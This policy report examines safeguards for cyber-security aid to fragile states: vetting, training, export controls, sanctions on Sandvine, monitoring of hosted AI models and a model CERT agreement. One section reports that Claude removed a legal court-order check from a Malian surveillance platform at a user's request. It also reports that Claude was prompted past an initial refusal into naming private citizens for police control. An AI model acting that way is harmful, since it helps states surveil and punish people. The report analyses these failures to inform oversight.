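| Export licenses | Legal analysis of EU rules | The definition leaves large gaps | Very weak |
| Sanctions on a supplier | US action against Sandvine | The company reports leaving dozens of countries | Weak, though moderate for the effect on the company |

### Vetting under the Leahy laws

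Two American statutes, the Leahy laws, bar aid to any unit of a foreign security force if the US government has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights. One covers State Department aid, and the other covers training, equipment and other help from the Defense Department. The State Department's human rights bureau oversees the vetting of units, and American embassies do much of it.

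The standard of proof is low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights*, a guide for lawmakers. For State Department aid, Congress has defined information as credible if it "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred". Officials can't reject a report solely because its source has criticized American policy.

A unit can become eligible again if its government takes corrective steps. The Defense Department can also make exceptions for disaster relief and for humanitarian or national security emergencies, but it must tell Congress within 15 days (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A cyberattack that shut down a country's ports might count as such an emergency, so aid in response could be exempt from the ban.

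Auditors have mostly checked whether officials follow the rules. *Human Rights* (2013), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), called for better guidance, monitoring and training. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the report found that embassies applied the State Department's vetting guidance inconsistently, and the department later tried to improve. A later GAO report found weak vetting of aid to Egypt. Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the vetting laws, said it confirmed his suspicion that officials weren't applying them there as they should, according to VICE News' *The US Isn't Making Sure Its Military Aid to Egypt Stays Out*.

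Human Rights First's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* criticizes the government for disclosing little about which units it has refused, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because a low refusal rate could mean that most units have committed no abuses, that embassies propose only units they expect to pass, or that the checks miss abuses. To learn whether refusals change behavior, researchers would have to follow the refused units and compare them with similar units that received aid.

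The laws are also poorly suited to surveillance. They don't define a gross violation, so officials rely on other statutes and look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape. Those statutes also mention prolonged detention without charges, which could cover some jailed journalists. But a police laboratory that copies journalists' phones without physically harming anyone would probably pass vetting. The Colombian intelligence officers who gave paramilitaries lists of names would fail only if someone connected the lists to the killings.

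Vetting also relies on past conduct, but a national cyber center that opened last year has no record to check. Its staff may not have been able to monitor anyone until the donor's equipment arrived. Congress could add unlawful surveillance to the list of violations, which would help with agencies that already spy on critics. For a new agency, a donor would learn more by asking who gives it orders and who else can use its tools.

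Some aid falls outside the Leahy laws. The Interior Department, for example, funded conservation groups that supported foreign park rangers, some of whom allegedly committed abuses. A cyber program that another civilian agency paid for might also fall outside them. The laws don't apply to commercial sales either, so they wouldn't require anyone to vet a ministry that bought access to Anthropic's models without US government money.

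### What human rights training did in Liberia

The United States spent almost $15 billion training more than 2.3 million foreign military students between 1999 and 2016. Since 2017, American law has required all programs that build foreign forces' capacity to include some teaching on human rights and civilian control of the military. But in 2019, auditors found that neither the Defense Department nor the State Department had evaluated whether its human rights training worked, according to HSToday.

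Liberia is a better test than most countries because the United States rebuilt the Liberian army from scratch after the civil war ended in 2003 and heavily emphasized human rights. *Mixed Messages* (Joyce, 2021) describes a December 2017 survey of 270 Liberian soldiers, about 15 percent of the army.

Joyce randomly assigned 126 soldiers to a treatment group and 144 to a control group. The treatment group heard a story in which business owners strike over a tariff increase and people protest in the streets. The police are managing the protests, but the president orders the army to stop them, and the army's commander refuses. The story sets respect for human rights against obedience to civilian leaders, both of which the Americans had taught. Liberian army leaders had helped design the story and considered the order clearly illegal. The control group answered a question about peacekeeping instead.

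All the soldiers then rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that the army should put the people's security above the government's. Those who had heard the story scored nearly 0.25 points lower, about 8 percent of the scale's range. They were also twice as likely to choose an answer that favored sticking together or completing the mission over any principle. Their support for democracy didn't change significantly.

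The drop in support for human rights was statistically significant among soldiers with American training. But in the control group, soldiers with more American training supported human rights more strongly. Joyce concludes that soldiers did absorb the lessons, but put the unity of the army first when those lessons conflicted. The published version, *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022), reaches the same conclusion.

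The weakest claim is that training made the drop larger. Only 49 soldiers had no American training, 27 of them in the control group. If answers varied equally among trained and untrained soldiers, the estimate for the untrained was about half as precise, so the study could easily have missed a similar drop among them. Soldiers also weren't assigned to training at random. Those who were trained had served longer and were more likely to command others, which might itself explain why they worried more about unity.

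Another weakness is that the control group heard nothing about protests. Some soldiers may have become less supportive of human rights because the story made them think about disorder, whether or not they noticed a conflict between principles. Survey answers also don't show what soldiers would do if a real president gave the order.

The Liberian program also shows how easily training can fade. Its first class got three weeks of intensive lessons on human rights, the laws of war and relations with civilian leaders, but the State Department cut these lessons for later classes to save money. When an American team returned in 2017 to help design new courses, it found one working computer on the training base and none of the old course materials.

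Joyce (2022), in *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries*, recommends telling soldiers clearly what to do when the two principles conflict, and putting more effort into building institutions. American officers often avoid the subject. A Defense Department official told Joyce that foreign soldiers who ask what to do about an illegal order from civilians get "54 different answers".

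An analyst in a cyber center could face a similar conflict if a minister asked for a journalist's login records. A general lecture on privacy probably wouldn't help much. A written rule requiring a judge's approval for such searches, and a lawyer to call, would at least give the analyst a reason to refuse. Nobody seems to have tested this with cyber staff.

### Checking surveillance aid before approving it

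A donor can also assess the human rights risks of a project before paying for it. The European Union had a chance to do this with its Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, which it created in 2015 to address irregular migration and its causes in 26 countries. Some of the fund's projects built biometric databases or supplied surveillance equipment. Campaign groups that later complained said that, during a crackdown on activists, Niger received drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping center and a device for intercepting mobile phones.

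Privacy International and five other groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The European Commission, which managed the fund, replied that no law required it to assess human rights impacts first. It said that experts reviewed each project and donor governments had to approve it, and that the Commission could suspend funding if a government abused people's rights. It had also told one of the groups that it had no mandate to monitor how governments used the tools after a project ended.

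The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*, issued in November 2022, found these measures insufficient. Her staff reviewed 20 actions, and the documents for only three clearly identified a specific human rights risk and proposed a way to reduce it. Most of the risk sections dealt with logistics. The approval committee could have as few as five working days to read a proposal, and there was no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the recipient countries.

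The Ombudsman also pointed out that suspending funds comes too late and apparently wouldn't work for transfers of technology or skills. A government that already has a wiretapping center can keep wiretapping after the payments stop.

The Ombudsman's staff could read the Commission's files, so the finding is good evidence that the assessments were missing. It doesn't show that assessments would have prevented abuse, or even that Niger misused the equipment, because the Ombudsman asked only whether the Commission had done its work carefully.

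She suggested that the Commission require a separate human rights assessment for every future trust fund project, with measures to reduce the risks. There is no good public evidence of what the Commission changed afterward. By October 2022, her office had opened two more inquiries, one into the EU's border agency, Frontex, and one into the EU's diplomatic service, according to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*.

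Governments can also assess the wrong risk. Norway held up its delivery of phone-unlocking tools to Serbia over the security of sensitive data, then let it go ahead. It would have learned more by asking whose phones the police could search and who could stop them. Answering similar questions about a package like the national gateway filter offered to the imagined finance ministry would mean reading the country's surveillance laws and talking to its lawyers and journalists, which nobody can do properly in five working days.

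### What the EU's export rules cover

Export licensing lets a government block a sale before the equipment ships. The European Union rewrote its rules on dual-use exports in 2021, partly in response to governments' use of surveillance technology against protesters during the Arab Spring. The rules define cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed" to watch people covertly through data on computer and phone networks. Controls depend on the risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law (Wernick, 2024, *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*).

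This definition fits spyware well but leaves out much of the equipment that governments have used against citizens. Street cameras aren't covert, although Wernick notes that just knowing they might be watched can discourage people from exercising their rights. The regulation's preamble also treats items for purely commercial uses, including billing and network security, as generally free of such risks. But Ethiopia's security officials got call records from a telecoms company's customer management system, and Geedge sold Myanmar's filter as a "secure web gateway". A European company with similar products might argue that it needed no license.

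The condition about repression also depends on what the seller knows. Niagara Networks, an American company whose tapping devices ended up in Pakistan's filter, said it doesn't know who its end users are or how they use its products, The New Arab reported. Niagara isn't subject to EU rules, but a European company that sells through distributors could know just as little. Asking sellers to identify end users would be a more useful reform than adding products to a list.

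AI services probably fall outside the definition. A general model that reads security logs for a bank isn't "specially designed" for covert surveillance, even if a ministry uses it to search employees' mail. It is also unclear whether hosted access counts as an export. The rules cover sending software abroad electronically, but a hosted model stays on the supplier's computers, and only questions and answers cross the border. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it. EU rules would seldom apply to the strongest hosted models anyway, because those models are American. The order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 shows that a government can restrict hosted access.

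Licensing figures would only partly show whether the rules work, because they leave out companies that decide they don't need a license. Governments can also license the activities that critics fear, as the United States did with Project Raven.

### How sanctions changed Sandvine

In February 2024, the US Commerce Department put the Canadian company Sandvine on its Entity List. The department said governments had used Sandvine's deep packet inspection products for mass censorship and monitoring, and to target activists, including with spyware. The Committee to Protect Journalists says Sandvine's buyers included Egypt and Belarus. According to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*, the listing meant that Sandvine could receive American goods and technology only with a special license, which officials would probably refuse.

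Sandvine was in a "state of crisis" from the day of the listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries, Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024). New owners took over that summer. In September, the company announced that it had left 32 countries, would leave 24 more and would replace its chief executive. It admitted that governments had misused its products and that its earlier responses had been insufficient.

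The United States removed Sandvine from the Entity List on October 21, 2024, eight months after adding it. The company had not finished leaving 24 of the 56 countries. In *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised that officials would monitor the company closely. In *Proceed with caution* (2024), Access Now credited sanctions and campaigners with changing Sandvine but warned against removing companies from the list too early.

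In March 2025, Sandvine completed its restructuring and emerged as AppLogic Networks. The table compares its main promises with what is known about them.

| Promise | Deadline | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave government customers in Egypt | March 31, 2025 | The company says it did, and rights groups want proof |
| Leave other customers in Egypt and all customers in the remaining countries | December 31, 2025 | The company reports leaving "over 20" non-democracies |
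| Give 1 percent of profits to digital rights groups | From 2025 | The company reports one donation, to a group it hasn't named |
| Consult people affected by its products | None | It joined a human rights forum as an observer, but it and Access Now accuse each other of canceling meetings |

In February 2026, Access Now, CPJ and nine other organizations told AppLogic Networks that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. Their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), asked for documents proving that the company had left Egypt and a report on any equipment still there. AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business or owns hardware in Egypt.

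Sandvine equipment could still be in use despite that reply, because customers normally own the machines they have bought. But the blocked websites don't prove that it is, since Egypt could be blocking them with another company's products. The letter's most specific example, the blocking of the news site Zawia3 on February 20, 2025, came before the deadline for ending business with government customers.

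The timing strongly suggests that the listing changed Sandvine's behavior. The company kept selling to repressive governments through years of criticism, then announced an overhaul seven months after the listing. It said it had worked out the changes with the Commerce and State Departments. But most of the evidence for the exits comes from the company and the US government, and both have an interest in calling the reforms a success.

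Sanctions have had a more mixed effect on NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus spyware. The United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, in November 2021, and it was still there almost four years later, when American investors bought control of it. In 2025, US immigration authorities also revived a contract with Paragon, another Israeli spyware maker, which will make it harder for the United States to persuade other governments not to buy spyware.

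### When and why Sandvine left Pakistan

Sandvine reportedly ended its contract in Pakistan in 2023, but the United States didn't list the company until February 2024, so the listing can't have caused the exit. Several accounts nonetheless use Pakistan as evidence that sanctions backfire. Global Voices attributed the exit to US sanctions, and Lantern made the same connection.

Fairly strong evidence dates Sandvine's exit from Pakistan to 2023. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) found trade records of Sandvine equipment going to the country as early as 2017, and files from Geedge showing that Geedge replaced the system in 2023. The Globe and Mail gives the same year for Sandvine's exit and says that it came amid growing scrutiny of the company's work in Pakistan.

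It is less clear why Sandvine left Pakistan. It may have expected sanctions, reacted to bad publicity, or found the contract no longer attractive. The company's September 2024 announcement doesn't clarify this, because Egypt is the only country it names among those it was leaving or had left. Pakistan is therefore poor evidence of what sanctions do, although it is good evidence of what can happen after a Western supplier leaves.

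### Whether a rival fills the gap

A common objection to sanctions is that a rival replaces the supplier that leaves. Lantern makes this argument from the case of Pakistan, where Geedge replaced Sandvine. Geedge brought better tools for blocking VPNs, so people trying to get around Pakistan's filter may have ended up worse off. AppLogic Networks told The Globe and Mail that any Sandvine hardware Geedge reused was ordinary equipment without special capabilities. If that is right, Geedge might still have been able to use the machines even if Sandvine had withheld its software and updates.

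Other evidence supports the objection. Ethiopia moved from Hacking Team's spyware to Cyberbit's. Nearly two-thirds of the surveillance AI deals with autocracies and weak democracies involved neither Chinese nor American companies. Few competitors seem to have followed Sandvine's example, and AppLogic Networks describes itself as the only networking vendor that has chosen to limit its business to democracies.

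Still, a replacement can cost more, take time or work less well. European export bans, for example, had left Myanmar with fewer suppliers. If rivals fully replaced Sandvine in, say, four-fifths of the 56 countries, about 11 would still have weaker filters than before. That benefit could disappear, though, if the replacements in the other 45 were more capable than Sandvine's system, as Geedge's apparently was in Pakistan.

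Sanctions also work better on some suppliers than on others. Sandvine had a lot to lose because it depended on American technology and wanted customers in democracies. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home and to autocracies has less to lose, but probably still something, since Geedge's research partners complained of a shortage of AI chips.

Leaving whole countries also hurts defenders, because internet providers use Sandvine's products to manage traffic and counter security threats. A rule that excludes every non-democracy would exclude many fragile states, including those whose governments want only the protective functions. A narrower ban on selling traffic inspection for use at national gateways would still let those governments buy protection for a ministry's own network.

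Sandvine's 56 exits could provide a much better test than Pakistan alone. Researchers could use censorship measurements to see whether websites and VPNs became easier to reach in the countries Sandvine left, compared with similar countries it had never supplied. Sandvine would first have to publish the full list of countries and the date it left each one.

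## How safeguards in products, contracts and local institutions have performed

Sandvine can't easily stop a former customer from using machines the customer owns. A supplier keeps more control if the tool runs on the supplier's computers.

### How a developer can monitor a hosted model

When a national CERT uses a hosted AI model, the developer can intervene at several points:

1. Before granting access, it checks who the customer is and decides which functions to allow.
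2. When a request arrives, the model can refuse it, or separate software can block it.
3. Afterward, the developer can search its records for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account asking about hundreds of named people.
4. If it finds abuse, it can limit how much the account uses the model, demand a new login check, move the customer to a lower tier or remove access. OpenAI lists all of these options in its action plan.

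A developer cannot oversee how a ministry uses an open-weight model on its own machines. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but a skilled user can often retrain it to comply. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could still keep records of its use, so oversight depends mainly on who runs the model.

### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on this kind of monitoring. It describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case closest to cyber aid is in Mali. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to write most of the software for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile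 networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognizes people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags users of VPNs and encryption.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed that requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number.

Anthropic banned the consultant, but this didn't stop Lakana 360, which runs on local machines with other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that other banned or frustrated users had also moved to open-source models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The consultant used Claude to design the software but not to analyze the dossiers, so Anthropic could see the platform being built but not whom it was used against.

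The Kenyan and Sudanese cases involved propaganda. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of 50 political posts meant to look like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic found the account after a tip from OpenAI and saw no evidence of government involvement. Anthropic linked the Sudan operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user in that case used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN.

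Monitoring worked best when it detected a project early. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later, more intrusive stages on real targets.

Anthropic also describes failures. Claude refused Iranian security units' explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. In a Chinese case, Claude at first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it helped produce guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". These failures are worrying for cyber defense because software that finds intruders can also find leakers.

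A defensive label can also mislead. A Turkish company's platform was presented as a cyber intelligence tool but ran about 1,000 fake accounts to influence Malaysian politics. Its operator sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator but apparently did not get one.

These cases don't show what share of abusers Anthropic catches, because it chose them for being notable and can't report the abuse it missed. An official who looks up one journalist among thousands of routine log searches would probably be much harder to spot than a consultant building a national wiretapping system.

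Developers could estimate what share of forbidden searches they miss by having outside testers make 100 of them from ordinary CERT accounts without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 40, its true detection rate for such searches would probably be between 30 and 50 percent. I know of no developer that has published such a test for surveillance.

### What the logs reveal about the recipient

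A recipient government could reasonably object that these logs expose its secrets to a foreign company. A CERT's requests might show which machines are unpatched, how its networks connect and which attacks succeeded. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets American authorities compel American cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad.

Even Israel, a close American ally, worried that foreign courts could obtain data it stored with American companies. In 2021, it signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus. +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that the contract requires the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court makes them hand over its data and forbids them to say so. The warning would be a payment to Israel based on the foreign country's dialing code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United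 States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law.

Most fragile states could not negotiate such terms, but they could ask for simpler protection. The CERT could replace names and internet addresses with codes before sending data abroad, and the developer could promise to delete its records after a fixed period. But the codes would also stop the developer from noticing that a search concerned a journalist, so someone independent in the country would need to hold the key to the codes and check the searches.

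### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

A cloud storage supplier that doesn't open its customers' files sees less of what they do than the supplier of a hosted model. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, according to a later Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

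In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviews included interviews with dozens of employees.

After The Guardian's story, Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate the allegations. Investigators found supporting evidence in Microsoft's business records, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25, the company announced that it had disabled those services. Microsoft's president acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

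Microsoft kept protecting Israel's networks against attack. This is a useful precedent for cyber aid because it shows that a supplier can withdraw the services used for surveillance without leaving the whole country undefended.

Microsoft's cut-off probably came too late to affect the archive. Unit 8200 appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, about six weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment. The Nimbus contract reportedly forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks their terms, so the archive may have gone to a supplier with less power to restrict its use.

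Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter checks before national security contracts and describes a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The checks might prevent some abuse, and the channel might have exposed this case sooner, but there are no published results for either.

The table compares the control that suppliers had in this and other cases.

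| Arrangement | What the supplier could see | What it could stop | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer hosts the AI model | Requests and answers | A function or a whole account | The consultant in Mali, while he used Claude |
| A cloud company stores the buyer's data | Its own business records, unless it opens customers' files | Storage and other hosted services | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
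| The buyer runs a licensed product | Usually little | Licenses and updates | Cellebrite's suspension of customers in Serbia |
| The buyer runs an AI model on its own machines | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Lakana 360 after deployment |

### Where to put a national CERT

Many specialists recommend keeping national computer emergency response teams (CERTs, also called CSIRTs) separate from intelligence and police agencies. In *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response*, Morgus, Skierka and colleagues (2015) argue that a national CERT shouldn't be part of such an agency or report directly to one. They also argue that it shouldn't censor content or gather intelligence for any purpose except securing networks. They drew on 67 interviews, mostly in the United States and Europe.

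The best evidence for this advice comes from *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), which draws on consultations with staff from 12 national CERTs and several international bodies. It reports that a CERT's ties to the defense sector can make other organizations less willing to share information about attacks. A hospital, for example, may hesitate to report a break-in if it thinks the intelligence service will read the report. None of the 12 countries is among the most fragile, and the study doesn't measure how much reporting falls.

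I know of no study that compares how often civilian and intelligence-run CERTs take part in repression. In 2015, Morgus and colleagues called for more data on CERTs' effectiveness, and that data is still lacking. A fair comparison would have to account for the type of government, since a ruler who wants to spy on opponents may be more likely to put the CERT under an intelligence service.

Civilian control of a national computer emergency response team (CERT) offers limited protection against repression. Uganda's CERT was under a civilian technology authority, but the police still spied on the opposition politician Bobi Wine. Tanzania's is part of the communications regulator, which also polices online content and in October 2024 suspended a newspaper publisher's online licenses for 30 days over an animated video about missing people. Even a university team can have conflicting loyalties.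 Carnegie Mellon's CERT center was reported in 2015 to have helped the FBI identify users of Tor, the anonymous browsing software.

A civilian CERT still seems worth having. In the roughly two in five African countries without a national CERT, donors may be able to influence the powers of any new one from the start.

### Whether aid can go around the government

Donors could instead help the organizations that attackers target. Each option avoids some risks and leaves others:

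- **Hospitals:** Patching and backups protect patients without strengthening the police. But many hospitals belong to the state, and officials may be able to demand medical records.
- **Banks:** They usually have more money and engineers than ministries. A sector CERT can pass them warnings and help with attacks, a model that countries around the world have copied, according to Ethembabaoglu et al. (2026). But a government may already have the legal power to read their customers' records.
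- **Journalists and activists:** Help with phone security protects the people most at risk from surveillance. A hostile government may ban the tools or treat foreign funding as a reason to arrest them.
- **Regional bodies:** AfricaCERT, a forum of African response teams, can act as a last resort when no other team is available. It can help countries without a CERT, but it probably can't replace staff who know the local networks.

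Private groups can also move faster than governments. South Africa has a new private-sector cybersecurity center, while a state coordination center promised a decade ago still doesn't exist, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026).

None of these routes protects the tax office or the passport system, which people also depend on. I would combine narrow help for those agencies with direct support for hospitals and journalists. No study seems to have compared the effects of these routes on repression.

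### When the law treats speech as a cyber threat

A civilian CERT with narrow tools can still help punish critics if the law defines their speech as cybercrime. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 made it a crime to knowingly send false messages to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety", with up to three years in prison. The same act put the national security adviser's office in charge of creating a national CERT and a forensic laboratory.

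In 2022, the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that this provision violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria to change it. Nigeria narrowed it in 2024, mainly to pornographic messages and to false messages meant to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. Yet that May, police held the journalist Daniel Ojukwu for more than a week for allegedly violating the act, after he reported on suspected misuse of public money.

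An aid agreement that lets a CERT fight "cybercrime under national law" could allow it to trace the author of an embarrassing article. It would be safer to define the CERT's work by technical harm, such as unauthorized access, data theft or service disruption.

The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could spread this problem across borders. Most of the offenses it defines concern acts such as hacking, online fraud and sharing child sexual abuse material. But it also requires members to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Nigeria's original offense would have fallen below that threshold, but a government could meet it by raising the maximum sentence.

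The convention says that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, and members can refuse a request if they have substantial grounds to believe that its purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. These protections depend on the requested government noticing the purpose and choosing to refuse. The convention also encourages technical assistance for investigators, which governments could cite when asking for surveillance tools. It is too new for there to be good evidence of its effects.

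### What courts have stopped

Courts can sometimes limit a whole surveillance system. In February 2021, South Africa's Constitutional Court declared the state's bulk interception of communications unlawful because no law authorized it. The investigative journalism group amaBhungane had brought the case after its managing partner, Sam Sole, learned that the state had recorded his phone calls. The court also found that the law on targeted interception lacked safeguards, including a duty to tell people afterward that the state had spied on them.

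The victory was partly temporary, because a law signed in 2025 gave bulk interception a legal basis. Outsiders also can't easily check whether an intelligence service has switched a system off. Still, the ruling forced the government to seek parliament's permission, which at least made the program public.

A Kenyan case came closer to cyber defense. The communications regulator wanted to connect a system to mobile operators' networks, saying it would find counterfeit and stolen phones. The High Court blocked the system in 2018 on privacy grounds, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2020. Both cases depended on people who could afford to sue and judges willing to rule against the government, which many fragile states lack.

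### A model agreement for a CERT

Suppose a donor offers a fragile state five years of support for a new national CERT with 12 staff. The agreement below combines the safeguards discussed so far. "Tested" means someone has used a similar safeguard and outsiders know roughly what happened, even if it worked badly. "Partly tested" means the evidence is indirect or covers only part of the clause. The ratings are the author's judgment.

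| Clause | Terms | Status | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose | The CERT handles break-ins, data theft and disruption, never speech | Untested | Experts recommend it, but nobody has measured its effect |
| 2. Home | A civilian ministry without police, intelligence or censorship powers runs the CERT | Partly tested | Interviews suggest that defense ties reduce trust |
| 3. Tools | The CERT gets patching, backups, account security and detection for government machines, but no national traffic inspection or phone unlocking | Partly tested | No known abuse of the narrow emergency tools given to Costa Rica or Vanuatu |
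| 4. Usage records | The AI developer hosts the model, checks requests and keeps records for 90 days | Partly tested | Anthropic caught the consultant in Mali, but its miss rate is unknown |
| 5. Local auditor | An independent auditor holds the key to coded names and publishes a yearly report | Untested | None found |
| 6. Searches for named people | The software runs them only after the auditor confirms a judge's order | Partly tested | Legal requirements alone failed in Mali and Pakistan |
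| 7. Partial suspension | The donor can stop log searches after credible evidence of abuse, while patching continues | Tested | Microsoft did something similar, but Unit 8200 had already moved its data |
| 8. Continuity | The CERT gets 90 days' notice of other cut-offs and a small backup model of its own | Untested | The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models shows the need |
| 9. Priority | No other contract can stop the supplier from enforcing these terms | Untested | Project Nimbus reportedly does the opposite |
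| 10. Outside checks | The donor funds an independent laboratory where journalists can have their phones tested | Partly tested | Amnesty's tests exposed abuse in Serbia |

Some of these clauses conflict. The backup model in clause 8 would keep the CERT running if it lost access to the hosted model, but it would also let staff avoid the records in clause 4. The donor could reduce this risk by choosing a model just large enough to rank patches and sort alerts, though staff could still misuse it. The supplier's government could also override the promise of notice, as the US government did in June 2026.

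Suppose the interior minister wants to know which civil servant spoke to a newspaper. The CERT's director could refuse, citing clause 1 of the agreement. If the minister found a compliant judge, the auditor might have to let the search go ahead, but could mention it in the yearly report. The donor could then suspend log searches, but the minister could send police to copy the mail server instead.

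Clauses 4 to 7 would therefore make this abuse slower and easier to discover, but a determined minister could still get around them. Clause 3 protects people outside the government more firmly, since the CERT would hold little data about them for a minister to demand. If the government would accept only one clause, I would choose clause 3.
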